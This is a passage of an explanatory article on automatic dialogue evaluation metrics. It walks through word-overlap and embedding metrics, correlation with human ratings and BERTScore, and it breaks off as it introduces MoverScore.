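# Automatic metrics for dialogue quality: how BERTScore, BLEURT, DialogRPT and USL-H work and how well they track human judgement

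## What the metrics score and how they are tested

An automatic dialogue metric is a program that scores a chatbot's reply as a substitute for a human rating. Most of the work concerns open-domain chat, which has no set task, so there is no completed booking or solved problem to show that the chatbot did well. Four metrics from 2019 and 2020 take different approaches. BERTScore compares the reply with one that a human wrote. BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings. DialogRPT was trained on votes and comments from the discussion site Reddit. USL-H combines separate scores for whether a reply is understandable, sensible and likeable. Dialogue researchers borrowed BERTScore and BLEURT from machine translation and similar tasks.

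Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) write in *MEDAL* that the field increasingly relies on LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate dialogue. They add that most of the human-rated conversations available for testing any metric predate such models.

### Why developers want a number

Asking people is the obvious way to learn whether a reply is good, but it is slow. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) timed raters who earned about 20 dollars an hour and judged 400 conversations of about 30 messages each. Scoring a conversation turn by turn on eight qualities took a median of 19.9 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for scoring it once as a whole on the same eight. At the slower rate, scoring all 400 conversations would take about 133 hours and cost about 2,650 dollars, with only one person rating each turn.

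A developer who is adjusting a chatbot needs feedback after every small change. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) points out that waiting a few days for human ratings each time would stall the work (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by machine). Researchers therefore usually rely on automatic scores during development and keep human rating for a final check, according to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021). If a metric's scores agree poorly with human judgement, months of tuning can produce a chatbot that people like less, a concern that *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) raises about the metrics then in use.

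Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, want automatic metrics to supplement human rating rather than replace it. They still consider human rating the most reliable method, despite its cost and inconsistency.

### Context, reply and reference

Up to three texts go into a metric. The context *c* is the conversation up to the point where the reply comes. The reply *r* is the single turn to be scored. The reference *g* is a human-written reply to the same context, which serves as a standard of comparison. Yeh and colleagues accordingly define a metric as a function that turns the three into a score *s*:

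$$f(c, r, g) \to s$$

A metric that needs *g* is reference-based. A reference-free metric computes its score from *c* and *r* alone, so it can also score a live chat with a user, where nobody has written a reference. Many reference-based metrics, including BERTScore and BLEURT, use only the reply and the reference, not the context.

That omission matters because a conversation can usually continue in more than one good way, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller who tells a 911 operator about a break-in. The reference reply in the dataset is "When was this break-in?" But the operator could just as well ask "Was anything stolen?" or "Is anyone hurt or injured?", or say "I will send someone right away." The last reply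 shares no words with the reference and isn't a question, so a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will mark it down even though it is a good reply.

The problem extends beyond hand-picked examples. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four more replies for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Other workers rated a sample and judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original references.

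The reference is also not always the best reply available. Mehri and Eskenazi added a new human reply to contexts from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations built around interesting facts. Raters gave the new replies an average of 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality and the originals 4.25. The likely reason is that the new replies may have been written with the rating in mind, while the original speakers had to keep a whole conversation going.

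One partial remedy is to collect several references and score the reply against the closest one, but no practical collection covers every sensible reply.

### How people rate replies

To test a metric, researchers need replies that people have already rated. They usually take contexts from an existing collection, have several chatbots reply to them, and ask people to rate the replies. For the Topical-Chat part of their dataset, Mehri and Eskenazi used 60 contexts with six replies each, four from one chatbot run with different settings and two from humans. Three raters scored every reply on six questions. For "Maintains Context", the question closest to appropriateness, they judged on a scale of 1 to 3 whether the reply was a valid continuation of the conversation. For "Overall Quality", they gave their general impression on a scale of 1 to 5, in light of their earlier answers.

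Appropriateness is a narrower question than overall quality, but its wording still varies by dataset, with raters asked about relevance, coherence or sensibleness. Mehri and colleagues found no standard scheme, and most large rating efforts use their own definitions. Ratings of overall quality depend more on personal taste. In the Topical-Chat ratings, one rater emphasized naturalness, while another cared more about whether the reply used the background fact supplied with it.

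Other studies rate whole conversations. Mendonça and colleagues asked for judgements on eight kinds of fault, including irrelevance, repetition and lack of empathy, and for an overall assessment.

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that crowd workers rated more consistently on a continuous scale than on a Likert scale, which offers a few ordered steps such as 1 to 5. Likert scales are still common, but researchers average the ratings across raters, which gives finer-grained scores. For example, three people using a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages.

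How far do the raters agree with each other? Mehri and Eskenazi correlated the scores of each pair of raters, using the Spearman coefficient explained below, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

| Question | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Maintains Context | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Overall Quality | 0.72 | 0.66 |

(In PersonaChat, each speaker plays an assigned character.) These raters were dialogue researchers who did a trial round and then met to discuss it. Crowd workers tend to agree less. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) used three workers per task and reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.425 between them. So a metric's correlation of 0.4 with averaged ratings is rather better than it looks, at least on datasets where human raters correlate only slightly more with each other.

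### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Two coefficients carry most of the published results. Both run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each of *n* replies, let *a* be the human rating minus the average human rating, and *b* the metric score minus the average metric score. Summed over all the replies, the coefficient is

$$\text{Pearson} = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \times \sum b_i^2}}$$

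Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Take five possible answers to the caller with the break-in, with scores invented for the purpose:

| Reply | Human rating | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like pizza. | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| I don't know. | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Is it a nice house? | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Was anything stolen? | 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
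| Is anyone hurt or injured? | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The human ratings average 3 and the metric's scores average 0.4. Subtracting each average from its own set of scores, multiplying the two deviations for each reply and adding the products gives 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.9. The squared deviations sum to 10 for the ratings and 0.5 for the metric. The Pearson correlation is therefore 1.9 / √(10 × 0.5), or about 0.85.

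For Spearman there is a shortcut when no two scores tie. Take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each reply, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90$$

Only the swap between the second and third replies lowers Spearman. The swap also lowers Pearson, as does the 1.0 at the bottom of the table, which lies well off the line through the other points. If that score were 0.5, Pearson would rise to 0.90 and Spearman would not change. This sensitivity to a single extreme value is a known weakness of Pearson correlation. Rank-based coefficients have the opposite weakness, because a trivial difference in score can affect them as much as a large one.

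Some papers report Kendall's tau, which is the share of reply pairs that the metric puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Here, the metric orders 9 of the 10 pairs correctly and 1 incorrectly, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

Sai and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.7 from five samples could easily be luck, while the same figure from 500 is far stronger evidence. Papers therefore usually include a significance test, which estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a correlation that high.

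### Scoring replies, conversations or chatbots

The same ratings can yield very different correlations, depending on what counts as one data point.

Turn-level correlation treats every reply as a point, usually with the replies of all chatbots pooled. It bears on whether the metric can tell a good reply from a bad one. For dialogue-level correlation each whole conversation is a point, with one human score and one metric score; where raters judged single turns, researchers can average those. System-level correlation has one point per chatbot. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, write it out for *N* systems that each answer the same *M* inputs. If $x_{ij}$ is the metric's score for the answer of system *i* to input *j*, and $z_{ij}$ the human score, then

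$$C_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}\left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x_{ij}, \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij} \right) \quad \text{over } i = 1, \dots, N$$

where corr is any of the three coefficients.

Averaging each system's scores before correlating them with human ratings makes a large difference. On Topical-Chat, Mehri and Eskenazi report a Spearman correlation of 0.42 for their metric at turn level and 1.0 at system level. The metric misjudges many single replies, but over 60 contexts the errors largely cancel, and the averages rank the systems correctly. A handful of systems is also easier to rank than hundreds of replies, and with two systems the coefficient can only be 1 or −1, barring a tie. The system-level correlation matters to a developer choosing between two chatbots, but only the turn-level one is useful for picking the best of several candidate replies in mid-conversation.

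Gao and colleagues complain that some studies don't say clearly which grouping they used. They found that every change of grouping or coefficient altered the ranking of the metrics on a standard set of rated summaries, and that changing the grouping had a larger effect than changing the coefficient.

### BERT and GPT-2

Most of the newer metrics rest on a language model that somebody else had already trained, usually BERT or GPT-2.

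Such models represent text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or longer texts and are placed so that similar meanings lie close together. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed embedding. "Charge" then has the same numbers in "the police will charge him" as in "my phone won't charge". BERT computes a new embedding for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so the two uses of "charge" get different embeddings.

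BERT learned this ability through masked-word prediction, a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all, and picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. They hid most of these and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides.

The second exercise was next-sentence prediction. The model received two passages and had to tell whether the second followed the first; half the time, the second was a random passage from elsewhere. A whole family of dialogue metrics uses roughly the same method, with a context and a reply in place of the two passages.

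GPT-2 processes text in one direction only, predicting each word from all the words before it. It learned to do this from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), compared with 340 million for the larger of the two main BERT versions.

Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a narrower task. To fine-tune BERT, researchers add a small output layer and use examples with the right answers to adjust all the parameters slightly. Most of the computation has already been done by then, and Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on a single cloud processor for any of their tasks. A research group with a small budget can therefore turn BERT into a metric if it has training data. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but they are scarce,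 and many of the differences among dialogue metrics come from attempts to do without them. The last column below excludes the underlying language model's earlier training.

| Mechanism | Examples | What it reads | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching against a reference | BLEU (counts shared word sequences), BERTScore | Reply and reference | Nothing further |
| Regression on human ratings | ADEM, BLEURT | Reply and reference; ADEM also the context | Ratings of chatbot replies (ADEM) or of machine translations (BLEURT) |
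| Telling real replies from mismatched ones | RUBER | Context and reply; a second component compares reply and reference | Real conversations, plus replies taken at random from other conversations |
| Combining separate quality scores | USR, USL-H | Context and reply; USR also a background fact | Real conversations, with mismatched or damaged replies for contrast |
| Predicting social-media feedback | DialogRPT | Context and reply | Votes and comments on Reddit |
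| Prompting a large language model | LLM judges | Written instructions, context and reply; sometimes a reference | Usually nothing further |

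## Comparing a reply with a reference by shared words and word vectors

The simplest way to compare a reply with a reference is to count the words they share. To do this, dialogue researchers borrowed the metrics BLEU and METEOR from machine translation and ROUGE from automatic summarization.

### BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Since a reply of two safe words could reach perfect precision, BLEU also includes a brevity penalty *BP* for replies shorter than the reference. With |*r*| and |*g*| for the number of words in the reply and the reference,

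$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r| > |g| \\ e^{\,1 - |g|/|r|} & \text{if } |r| \le |g| \end{cases}$$

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the precisions. The usual choice of *N* is 4.

Suppose the reference for the 911 call is "I will send someone right away", and a chatbot replies "I will send an officer right away". Five of the reply's seven words are in the reference, and so are three of its six two-word sequences ("I will", "will send" and "right away"). The reply is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-2 is √(5/7 × 3/6), or about 0.60. BLEU-4 is 0, because no four-word sequence matches and one zero makes the geometric mean zero. Such zeros matter less when BLEU is used for its original purpose, scoring a whole test set from pooled counts. For single replies,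 researchers usually add smoothing, which replaces the zeros with tiny values.

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, tried to repair several weaknesses of BLEU, including its neglect of recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. METEOR pairs words one to one. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. *P* is the share of the reply's words that have a partner and *R* the share of the reference's words. Matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts form a chunk, and many small chunks suggest scrambled word order:

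$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P} \times \left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3\right)$$

The officer reply has five matched words in two chunks, which gives 0.79.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, which here is "I will send right away". It divides the length of this series by the length of the reply and by the length of the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

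Here are the three metrics on four possible replies, ignoring punctuation and capitals:

| Reply | BLEU-2 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will send an officer right away. | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| I will send someone tomorrow. | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Right away. | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Was anything stolen? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU-2 is highest for the reply that leaves the caller waiting until tomorrow. The other two metrics correctly score it below the better reply in the pair, though the margin on ROUGE-L is small. All three metrics score the sensible question at zero.

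Even in translation, where the source sentence determines most of what a correct output must contain, these scores match human ratings far better for whole systems than for single sentences. Banerjee and Lavie compared seven Chinese-to-English systems and found a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU. For single sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331.

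### Greedy matching, embedding average and vector extrema

Word embeddings let a metric give credit for related words, such as "policeman" for "officer". The three older embedding metrics use fixed, Word2Vec-style embeddings. They measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

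Greedy matching finds, for every word in one text, the most similar word in the other, and averages these best similarities. The result depends on which text comes first, so the metric takes the mean of both directions. Writing $e_w$ for the embedding of word *w*,

$$G(r, g) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r} \max_{v \in g} \cos(e_w, e_v), \qquad \text{greedy matching} = \frac{G(r, g) + G(g, r)}{2}$$

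The method comes from tutoring software. Rus and Lintean (2012), in *A Comparison of Greedy and Optimal Assessment of Natural Language Student Input*, used it to compare students' answers with model answers. In their data, a student's answer and the model answer shared more than half of their words because both referred to the same problem, whereas two good replies in a chat often share far fewer.

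Embedding average reduces each text to a single vector, the mean of its word embeddings, and compares the two vectors:

$$\text{embedding average} = \cos(\bar{e}_r, \bar{e}_g), \qquad \bar{e}_r = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r} e_w$$

Vector extrema also compares one vector per text, but builds it differently. In each dimension *d* it keeps the value furthest from zero:

$$e_{r,d} = e_{w^*,d} \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\max_{w \in r} |e_{w,d}|$$

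Two words with the embeddings (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.8, 0.2) have the average (−0.35, 0.55) and the extrema (−0.8, 0.9). Using the extrema is meant to favour informative words, because common words appear in many contexts and so should have values near zero.

### The 2016 test against human ratings

By the mid-2010s, researchers were publishing chatbot comparisons based on BLEU without much evidence that it suited dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested BLEU and the other metrics above. In its opening example, one speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is reasonable but has a BLEU score of 0. Matching synonyms wouldn't help much, since the reference reply turns the suggestion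 down and the chatbot's accepts it.

The study used casual conversations from Twitter and technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. Five models supplied replies. Three were retrieval models, which pick an existing reply from the collection. Two of these used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. One searched for an earlier context similar to the current one, and the other searched for a reply similar to the current context. The third retrieval model, the Dual Encoder, used neural networks to estimate how likely each stored reply was to be the real one. The other two models, a plain LSTM language model and HRED, generated new text word by word. HRED encodes each message separately before combining them.

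Before collecting human ratings, Liu and colleagues scored the models with the embedding metrics, which seemed to show clear differences between them. On Ubuntu, the Dual Encoder had an embedding average of 0.650, compared with 0.571 for the better TF-IDF model, and HRED had 0.580, compared with 0.130 for the plain language model. The margins of error were about 0.003.

For the human ratings, 25 volunteers from a computer science department judged 100 replies per collection on a scale of 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). There were 20 contexts with five replies each: one from a TF-IDF model, one from the Dual Encoder, one from HRED, one by a human, and one drawn at random from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. These are the turn-level correlations, with an asterisk where *p* is below 0.05:

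| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy matching | 0.212* | 0.199* | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Embedding average | 0.226* | 0.197* | −0.139 | −0.163 |
| Vector extrema | 0.210* | 0.184 | 0.092 | −0.003 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.167 | 0.129 | −0.026 | 0.019 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.358* | 0.387* | 0.038 | 0.059 |
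| BLEU-3 | 0.342* | 0.144 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342* | 0.139 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.948 on Twitter and 0.955 on Ubuntu. That is much higher than the agreement between single raters in the previous section, mainly because averaging over eleven or twelve people removes most of their individual disagreement. So noisy ratings can't explain why the metrics did poorly here.

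With only 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around BLEU-2's correlation of 0.358 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52, which overlaps heavily with the intervals of the embedding metrics. The study could also easily have missed a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.15 on Ubuntu, so the abstract's claim that the metrics correlate "not at all" there is slightly too strong. Liu and colleagues suspect that Ubuntu was harder because correct answers contain specific technical words that the models rarely produced, and perhaps because good answers vary more.

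BLEU-2's lead on Twitter also looks fragile. Its Spearman correlation fell to 0.203 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 were close to zero for most replies, and only four replies had a BLEU-4 above one billionth. Both metrics still correlated with the ratings because, with smoothing, one- and two-word matches slightly affected the scores. They were therefore noisy versions of BLEU-2.

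A reply's length also affected its word-overlap scores. Liu and colleagues divided the Twitter replies by whether their word count was within about six words of the reference's. Replies of similar length averaged 0.172 on BLEU-1 and 0.239 on METEOR, while the others averaged 0.101 and 0.207. The average human ratings were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference well within chance, and the embedding average did not differ significantly either.

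Embedding metrics can also give a bad reply a high score. In one Twitter exchange, a speaker who has "never felt more sad" asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The reference reply offers to listen and ends with "youre welcome". Raters disliked the reply under test, "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", but the embedding metrics scored it highly. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the repeated "i" and the similar embeddings of "happy" and "welcome". They argue that these metrics in effect measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

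### Several references per context

When there are several references, most metrics keep only the score for the closest one. BLEU instead credits each n-gram that appears in any reference, so a reply's matches can come from several references.

Real conversations supply only one reply per context, and longer contexts almost never recur word for word. *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015) therefore searched Twitter for replies to similar messages and kept the replies that human judges rated at least 4 out of 5. This left an average of 3.58 references per example.

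Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, kept the bad replies as well. They retrieved 15 candidates for each of 2,114 test messages from 29 million Twitter exchanges, and had five crowd workers rate each one. They then converted the ratings into weights *w* between −1 and 1. "The weather in russia is very cool", for instance, received −0.7 as an answer to an unrelated message. For reply $r_i$ with references $g_{ij}$, the precision becomes

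$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{k \in r_i} \max_{j:\,k \in g_{ij}} \left\{ w_{ij} \cdot \min(\#_k(r_i), \#_k(g_{ij})) \right\}}{\sum_i \sum_{k \in r_i} \max_j \left\{ w_{ij} \cdot \#_k(r_i) \right\}}$$

where *k* runs over the n-grams of the reply and $\#_k$ counts how often *k* occurs. Each match earns the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it, and a match found only in bad references costs points.

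With one reference, ordinary BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.260 with human judgement. Adding well-rated references raised it to 0.343, but adding the poorly rated ones as well lowered it to 0.318. DeltaBLEU with all the references reached 0.484. These figures look better than those of Liu and colleagues partly because each data point is the difference between two systems' scores, averaged over 100 replies.

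Gupta and colleagues, whose extra DailyDialog references appeared in the previous section, tested single replies. They collected ratings for 500 of them and found these Spearman correlations:

| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
| METEOR | 0.106 | 0.225 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| Embedding average | 0.030 | 0.125 |
| Greedy matching | 0.131 | 0.237 |
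| Vector extrema | 0.192 | 0.279 |

Every metric improved with more references, but none reached 0.3. Most of the gain came from the first three to five references, and there was little further improvement after about eight. More references also corrected the BLEU-2 ranking on the full test set, where a single reference had put three of four chatbots above human replies. With several references, human replies scored 0.164 and the best chatbot scored 0.106. Greedy matching and vector extrema, however, still placed one chatbot slightly ahead of the humans.

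*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a larger collection, DailyDialog++, with five new human replies for each of 19,071 contexts. A second group of annotators checked all the replies. Even so, metrics based on n-grams and fixed embeddings did poorly at telling relevant replies from random ones. Sai and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" to collect every relevant reply.

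Such datasets have stayed rare. *DRE* (2025) needed several good replies per context for two other collections and had the language model GPT-4 write them. That is cheap, and there is some evidence that model-written references can work. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used such references to score answers to users' instructions and found that BLEU came surprisingly close to specialised reward models (models trained to predict which answer people prefer), and that more references helped. But an instruction usually narrows down the answer more than a chat message does. Adding references may also not help with newer systems. In summarization, *References Matter* (2025) found that it raised the correlation with human ratings for the output of older systems but not for the output of large language models.

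### Which conclusions have held

The main finding of Liu and colleagues has held up well. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026), BLEU correlated at 0.081 with one human rater and 0.015 with another, while the two raters correlated at 0.555 with each other. *Lexara-RF* (2026) reports correlations of 0.18 for BLEU and 0.24 for ROUGE-L on chatbots that help users analyse data. The ranking of the metrics has been less consistent. BLEU-2 had the highest correlation on Twitter, but on DailyDialog with one reference its correlation was close to zero and vector extrema ranked first.

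Liu and colleagues also guessed that BLEU would do better when a system only has to put given content into words, and called for tests of this. The evidence is mixed. In question answering over a set of documents, *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that METEOR correlated "surprisingly well" with human scores. But *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) shows good outputs with BLEU scores of 0.05 to 0.07, even though the systems were given a specification of what to express. One output used "to cook fish" where the reference had "fish to cook".

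Liu and colleagues thought better representations of whole sentences were the most promising replacement for these metrics, because word counting would need too many references. They also suggested models that read the context and learn from human ratings, or learn to tell human replies from machine ones. Researchers later tried all of these approaches, and used BERT's context-dependent embeddings to build a direct successor to greedy matching.

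## BERTScore: matching words by their meaning in context

BERTScore does greedy matching with BERT's context-dependent embeddings instead of fixed ones. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the weakness of word counting with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. With embeddings, a metric can match "imported" to "foreign" and "consumers" to "people".

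### The algorithm

BERTScore first splits the reply and the reference into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. BERTScore then runs each text through the language model separately. A model such as BERT has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new embedding for every token from the output of the layer below. BERTScore uses the embeddings from one layer. The "context" in "contextual embedding" is the rest of the same text, not the conversation before the reply.

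Next, the program scales every embedding to length 1, so that multiplying two of them gives their cosine similarity. It does this for every pair of tokens, which produces a matrix. Suppose the reference has two tokens, A and B, and the reply has three, with these invented similarities:

| | Reply token 1 | Reply token 2 | Reply token 3 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
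| Reference token B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text, even if that one already has a partner. Recall *R* is the average of the best similarities for the reference's tokens, and precision *P* the average for the reply's tokens. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With $e_i$ for the scaled embedding of token *i*,

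$$R = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g} \max_{j \in r} e_i^{\top} e_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j \in r} \max_{i \in g} e_i^{\top} e_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In the example, recall is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, precision is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.667, and F1 is 0.706. The older greedy matching metric takes the mean of precision and recall instead, which gives 0.708 here, so the two methods differ mainly in their embeddings.

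Recall drops when the reply leaves out something that is in the reference, and precision drops when the reply adds something. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the most reliable of the three for translation.

### Weighting and rescaling

An optional step gives rare tokens more influence, on the theory that they carry more of the meaning. The weight is the inverse document frequency (idf), computed from the *M* references in the test set:

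$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right)$$

A token that occurs in every reference has a weight of 0, and one that occurs in 1 reference out of 100 has a weight of 4.6. Recall and precision then become weighted averages. If B had three times the weight of A in the example, recall would fall to (0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675. In the translation tests, the weighting helped only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2023) warn in the documentation of their software, *bert-score 0.3.13*, that the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

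Raw scores are hard to read. In principle a cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, but BERTScore's values bunch together near the top, and even unrelated sentences score highly. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how high a score two unrelated sentences get. For each language and model, they paired a million random sentences with other random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and averaged the scores to get a baseline *b*. The rescaled recall is

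$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

and precision and F1 work the same way. An example in the software's documentation, where an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, implies a *b* of about 0.83 for the default English model. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.05 / 0.17, or 0.29, and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41.

Rescaling subtracts a constant from every score and divides the result by a positive constant, so it doesn't change the order of the replies or the scores' correlation with human ratings. A raw score of 0.88 looks excellent, but it becomes 0.29 after rescaling, which is easier to recognise as not very far above the score of a random sentence. Rescaling also makes the gaps between scores about six times as wide, but the wider gaps are no stronger evidence that one reply is better than another.

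### Tests on translation and captions

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, of which 351 translated text and 12 captioned images. The translation systems came from the 2016 to 2018 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also compares metrics. The researchers also ran smaller tests on paraphrases and shortened sentences, but none on dialogue.

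At system level, BLEU was already hard to beat. For the 16 German-to-English systems at WMT18, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.971, compared with 0.999 for BERTScore's F1. With only five systems translating from Turkish, F1 managed 0.499 and BLEU 0.657. The improvement was clearer for single sentences, where the test used Kendall's tau:

| Into English from | BLEU | YiSi-1 | RUSE | BERTScore F1 |
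|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.319 | 0.347 | 0.404 |
| German | 0.415 | 0.488 | 0.498 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 0.285 | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.397 |
| Finnish | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.311 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 0.145 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.218 | 0.264 |

BERTScore's win over RUSE is impressive because RUSE had learned from human ratings of earlier translations and BERTScore had no such training. YiSi-1 is the most informative comparison because it also matched words by their embeddings, but gave each word the same embedding in every context. Its developer later switched to BERT embeddings and got better results too.

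The captioning results depend heavily on which of the three scores is used. Across the 12 systems, recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones, and idf weighting raised this to 0.917. F1, the score generally recommended, had a correlation of only 0.322, lower than METEOR's 0.606. Precision had a correlation of −0.105.

To test whether BERTScore gives high scores to sentences that share words but differ in meaning, Zhang and colleagues used PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs made by swapping words. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", for example, have the same words but different meanings. They measured the probability that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary question pairs from the website Quora, BLEU reached 0.707 and BERTScore's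 F1 reached 0.761. On the PAWS pairs, BLEU dropped to 0.527, close to guessing. BERTScore did much better, at 0.685, but still got nearly a third of the comparisons wrong.

BERTScore can also rank a translation with a factual error too high, or a correct one too low. Zhang and colleagues compared how human raters and BERTScore ranked 560 German-to-English translations, from most to least similar to the reference. The reference for one translation named poor knowledge of German as a major obstacle to finding work, but the translation said English. Human raters ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of the equivalent 5ft 11in. Raters ranked it 124th and BERTScore ranked it 551st.

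Zhang and colleagues also used translation data to choose the model and layer. They tried twelve models and, for each, picked the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings from WMT16. This was layer 9 of 12 for the smaller of the two main BERT versions, and layer 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT that they recommend for English. Middle and upper-middle layers tended to work best, and agreement dropped sharply at the last layer. The layers chosen this way may not be the best ones for chat.

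### MoverScore

The main variant is MoverScore, which Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, developed at about the same time. It replaces greedy matching with optimal matching. Every token gets a share of its text's total weight of 1, and the program looks for the cheapest way to move all the weight from one text to the other. The cost of a move is the distance *d* between the two embeddings. With $F_{ij}$ for the amount that moves from token *i* of the reply to token *j* of the reference, and *u* and *v* for the weights of the tokens, the distance between the texts is

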